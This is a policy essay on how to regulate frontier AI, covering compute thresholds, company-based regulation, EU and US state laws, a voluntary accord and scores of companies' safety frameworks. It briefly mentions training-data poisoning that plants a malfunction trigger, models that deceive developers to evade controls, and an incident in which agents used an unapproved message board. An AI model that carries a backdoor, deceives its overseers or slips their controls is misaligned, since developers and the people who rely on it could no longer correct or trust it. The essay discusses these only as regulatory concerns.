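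The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes treating frontier models as a distinct category as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. They disagree over how to define the category and how much a general framework can still do for the models in it.

### The case for separate rules

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed case. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. The case for separate rules, as they and later writers have made it, has four premises:

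- Only a few companies build frontier models.
- Dangerous abilities arise while the developer is building a model, before any customer uses it.
- The necessary precautions would burden ordinary users of AI for little benefit.
- Voluntary commitments are not enough.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten frontier AI developers in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. A regulator could identify all of them. But the number of people who can use or modify a model grows quickly after release. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights online. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. The small number of developers is therefore a good reason to regulate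 before release, but it doesn't make enforcement easier afterward.

Some harms depend on how a model is built. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and people can then produce it wherever the model is available. A hospital that buys a chatbot also has little chance of detecting that the underlying model deceives its users. But Anderljung and colleagues note that users have drawn new abilities out of finished models by prompting them to reason step by step, and that customers can add abilities through further training or tools. They therefore want rules at every stage, including after release.

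Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the burden on ordinary users of AI with HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar services. On their reading, a business could have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The example shows how a binding law on AI use can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about a voluntary framework whose users choose the parts they need. A better example is one of the standards that Anderljung's group proposed, avoiding large jumps in ability between generations of a model, which a clinic that buys transcription software could not apply.

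Companies have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe without outside pressure, because outsiders would bear most of the harm. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a supervisor with power to punish violations, or licenses for releasing and possibly for developing frontier models. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which might benefit if licensing kept competitors out, although the paper notes that being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. The need for legal force does not by itself justify separate rules for frontier AI. Colorado once gave companies a legal incentive to follow the AI RMF, a general framework, and another legislature could do the same with a stronger one.

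### The case for one general framework

The most practical argument for a single framework is that it would give companies and developers a shared vocabulary. Dhiman finds that companies often handle the AI RMF, the AI Act and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard as separate projects, each with its own inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports. He proposes one set of controls and one body of evidence for all three. A bank that builds a loan-scoring product on a frontier model could then exchange information with the model's developer in the same terms. But Dhiman also identifies a widening gap between all three instruments and general-purpose and agentic AI. A shared vocabulary would not provide the missing tests for weapons uplift or loss of control.

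Rules for frontier AI also miss some dangers because they focus on general-purpose models. In an experiment that Anderljung and colleagues describe, researchers asked a drug-discovery system to find toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system was too specialized to count as a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded such tools, arguing that targeted laws suit them better. A general risk framework covers them from the start, even if only in broad terms.

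A model with no exceptional abilities can also cause widespread damage if enough organizations depend on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attackers who plant messages in a model's training data so that a signal can later make it malfunction. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all used that model, many services could fail at once. The catastrophe would then come from failures of reliability and security, which general frameworks treat as everyday concerns.

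General frameworks also apply to deployers, the companies that use models. California's SB 53 imposes duties on the company that trains a frontier model, but not on a logistics company that gives an agent built on that model access to its payment system. The logistics company could still use the AI RMF to limit the agent's permissions and decide who can switch it off. Schwab and colleagues conclude that duties on developers and duties on deployers cannot simply substitute for each other.

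These arguments are better reasons to keep a general framework than to rely on it alone. Anderljung and colleagues agreed, describing frontier rules as one part of a wider set of policies that would also urgently address the harms of existing systems.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

The remaining objection to separate rules concerns how they define a frontier model. Most frontier laws cover models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a Georgetown University paper from 2023, explains that this threshold is appealing because training compute is fairly easy to measure and correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do, and because the threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities from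 the resources that went into it, and could track those resources because chips and energy are scarce.

OpenAI's o1 models weakened the link between training compute and capability in September 2024. They reason before they answer, and do better on many tasks when given more time and computing power to reason. That computing happens after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53.

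More efficient training causes the same problem. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. Matching the ability of a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take only 10^26 in two years, and SB 53 covers only models above 10^26. The companies with the most money would keep building larger models, so the threshold could also cover many systems that were no longer near the frontier.

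Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from a saved copy. They also ask what happens when a covered model designs a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total but does not address artificial data. States could count differently, so a model might qualify as frontier in one state but not in another.

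Some governments can update their thresholds faster than others. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the EU's threshold itself, while California's SB 53 only requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's threshold each year and recommend changes, which the legislature would have to adopt. The center wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing center, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead.

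Regulating companies based on dangerous abilities found in their models would target the danger more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see a perverse incentive. If a company becomes subject to regulation only once someone finds such an ability, it has a reason not to look for one. The regulator would also need test results to know which companies it could ask for them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

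Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, regardless of which models they build. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation, in which many duties depend on a bank's size. They think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product, but a careless bank can quickly make a sound financial product dangerous.

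Rules about individual models also miss some of a company's most dangerous activities. A foreign government might steal a training method instead of a model. A developer might own a capable agent with little knowledge of biology and a weaker model with a great deal, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Hundreds of small models working together could do what none of them could do alone. A regulator that supervised the whole company could ask about all of these.

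A spending threshold also leaves a gap, because a company could spend $50 million modifying a model with published weights and still fall far below it. SB 53's findings include a similar concern that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

Existing laws already mix the two approaches. California's SB 53 tests the company when it imposes its fullest duties, which apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor substitute for spending. A start-up that had raised $10 billion and sold almost nothing would be exempt from those duties, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion a year. Under SB 53, even the largest companies' published safety frameworks only have to cover their frontier models, so a small but capable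 model can still fall outside them.

### The EU and state regimes

| Regime | Who is covered | What counts as catastrophe | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Cyber offense, CBRN misuse, loss of control or harmful manipulation, with no casualty figure | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and for signatories give the EU AI Office a safety framework | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
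| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publish a safety framework and reports on models; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Closely follows California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million per violation |
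| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Closely follows California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers, who can show that they meet them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

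The code's effect outside Europe is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for European customers. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures change the model itself and that maintaining a different version for each market would cost too much, so signatories would apply the measures worldwide.

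California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened experts to advise on a replacement (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The resulting law, SB 53, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months.

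The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already find in a substantially similar form outside AI models. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so even a very dangerous military use could fall outside the definition.

SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. The duty applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, and only when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the closest the law comes to requiring reports of near misses. If the Hugging Face break-in caused no injuries, the duty to report a case like it could depend on whether the agents' unapproved message board counted as deception.

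When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

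New York went further than California on supervision. Its Department of Financial Services will have a dedicated office that can write rules, and large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight. The department already supervises banks and insurers, the industries Ball and Ramakrishnan use as their model.

**Illinois.** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Auditors must have experience with frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026),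 the duty to have a safety framework also starts in January 2028. The penalty figures come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

The state fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a release. If delay cost a developer $10 million a day, a $1 million fine would equal less than two and a half hours of it. Fines for many violations, or fear of publicity, would give a developer more reason to comply. But individual victims cannot sue under any of the three state laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

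### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding."

Press accounts of the accord describe how a company should organize its oversight, but not what level of harm that oversight must prevent. A company could therefore appoint an auditor and a committee without deciding when it would withhold a model. The accord does cover companies in every state at once, and a public signature makes it harder for an executive to argue later that outside auditing is impractical.

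The federal government could adopt stronger rules. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is actively considering a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A company could appeal the body's decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics of the model fear that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would stifle companies.

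### What the companies have written

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all rely on documents that developers write about their own safety practices. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve of these documents (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The companies had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and six others that made the same promise had not done so.

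The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, weighted the criteria by importance, and gave equal weight to the four groups in the table below. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider."

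Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, then OpenAI at 33 percent, Google DeepMind at 20 percent and xAI at 16 percent, with Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision found for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Group of criteria | Median | Score from copying the best provisions | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | Almost no process for finding unknown kinds of risk |
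| Analyzing risks | 17% | 39% | Vague limits, such as "severe" harm |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | Open research questions in place of safeguards against loss of control |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | Seven companies with no mention of internal audit |

The governance result is the most damaging, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough. The weak safeguards against loss of control are easier to excuse, since nobody has a proven method for preventing it. The researchers also found that most companies leave themselves discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and that several judge risk relative to competitors. If every company judged risk that way, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

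The scores measure companies' documents rather than their safety, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and one that publishes promises it doesn't keep would score well. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers chose the benchmark and the weights themselves, and they had helped G42, which came third, write its document. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

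The assessment also predates enforcement of the state laws, so it covers what companies wrote voluntarily. In one early case, a legal duty to publish did not produce a stronger document. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but the researchers assessed the company's existing voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic has since replaced the voluntary policy. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

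SB 53 could still improve matters, because a large developer now breaks the law if it releases a new frontier model without publishing a summary of its risk assessments. But a developer that promised little can comply easily, and an Illinois auditor could confirm that it had kept all its commitments even if they were vague.

### Why frontier laws still need general standards

Outside standards could make companies' own documents more precise where they are vague. A hybrid approach builds on this idea, with a frontier law supplying the legal force and general standards supplying much of the content. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices." One argument is that a law that borrows from national standards will also be weak if those standards contain little on catastrophic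 risk.

The law's wording supports only part of this argument. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* says that safety frameworks "must show alignment with national and international standards," but the text in the AGORA archive requires a developer only to describe its approach to incorporating them. If NIST published a standard under which developers should withhold any model that doubles a novice's chance of completing a weapons-related task, one developer could adopt it and another could explain that it had considered the standard but preferred its own method. Both would meet the requirement to describe their approach.

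The standard would matter more for a developer that adopted it. SB 53 requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, so NIST's voluntary text would become enforceable against that developer. A release that broke the adopted rule could lead to a fine. But the law allows 30 days to publish a material change to a framework and the reasons for it. On a plain reading, the developer could drop the rule, release the model and explain the change afterward.

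The current AI RMF would give a developer that adopted all of it no weapons test and no threshold for stopping. The developer would have to rely on its own thresholds or on "industry-consensus best practices," which come from the companies SB 53 is meant to regulate. A thin general framework therefore weakens the law, but a strong one would help only to the extent that developers chose to use it.

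Developers could also draw on texts other than the AI RMF. The Key Practices that federal agencies published in October 2026 deal directly with agents that evade controls, and a developer could incorporate them without waiting for NIST to revise its main framework. Developers could also use the criteria in the EU's code of practice. However, SB 53 does not define "national standards," so a company could argue that voluntary federal guidance doesn't qualify.

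Under California's law, federal guidance can replace the state's incident reporting rules only if it is about as strict and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The AI RMF could not qualify, because it contains no comparable reporting rules. California could have set a similar minimum for the standards that developers incorporate into their frameworks, but did not.

Federal definitions can also affect which developers SB 53 covers. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must follow any definition in federal law or regulation as far as it fits SB 53's purposes. A narrow federal definition could therefore lead the department to recommend covering fewer developers.

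Illinois's auditors will need standards as well. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practices in their disclosures. An auditor who thinks a developer's test for weapons risks is too easy has no official test to compare it with. Auditors have clear grounds for an adverse report only if they find that a developer has broken the law or its own framework.

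### Federal preemption

Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That would generally take an act of Congress, a federal rule that Congress had authorized, or a court ruling. No federal statute appears to have preempted, or overridden, the three frontier laws, and Illinois passed its law after the order.

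DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act." It would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large frontier developers. A single authority would then check auditors' competence and independence nationwide, which Illinois cannot easily do. Virginia has asked state officials to study a similar system.

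Companies can also challenge state laws in court, as xAI has done in Colorado. New York limited the RAISE Act to models developed or operated in the state, which MultiState suggests may help the law survive a challenge.

The usual argument for preemption, that developers cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, is weaker for frontier AI laws than for most AI legislation because New York and Illinois largely copied California. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states. Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest one. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours for New York and Illinois will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

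According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office will be able to accept federal laws or guidance in place of the state's reporting rules, as California already can. A strict federal reporting rule could therefore replace these state rules without Congress preempting them. Congress would need to preempt state law mainly if it wanted a weaker rule or wanted to remove duties with no federal equivalent, such as Illinois's audits.
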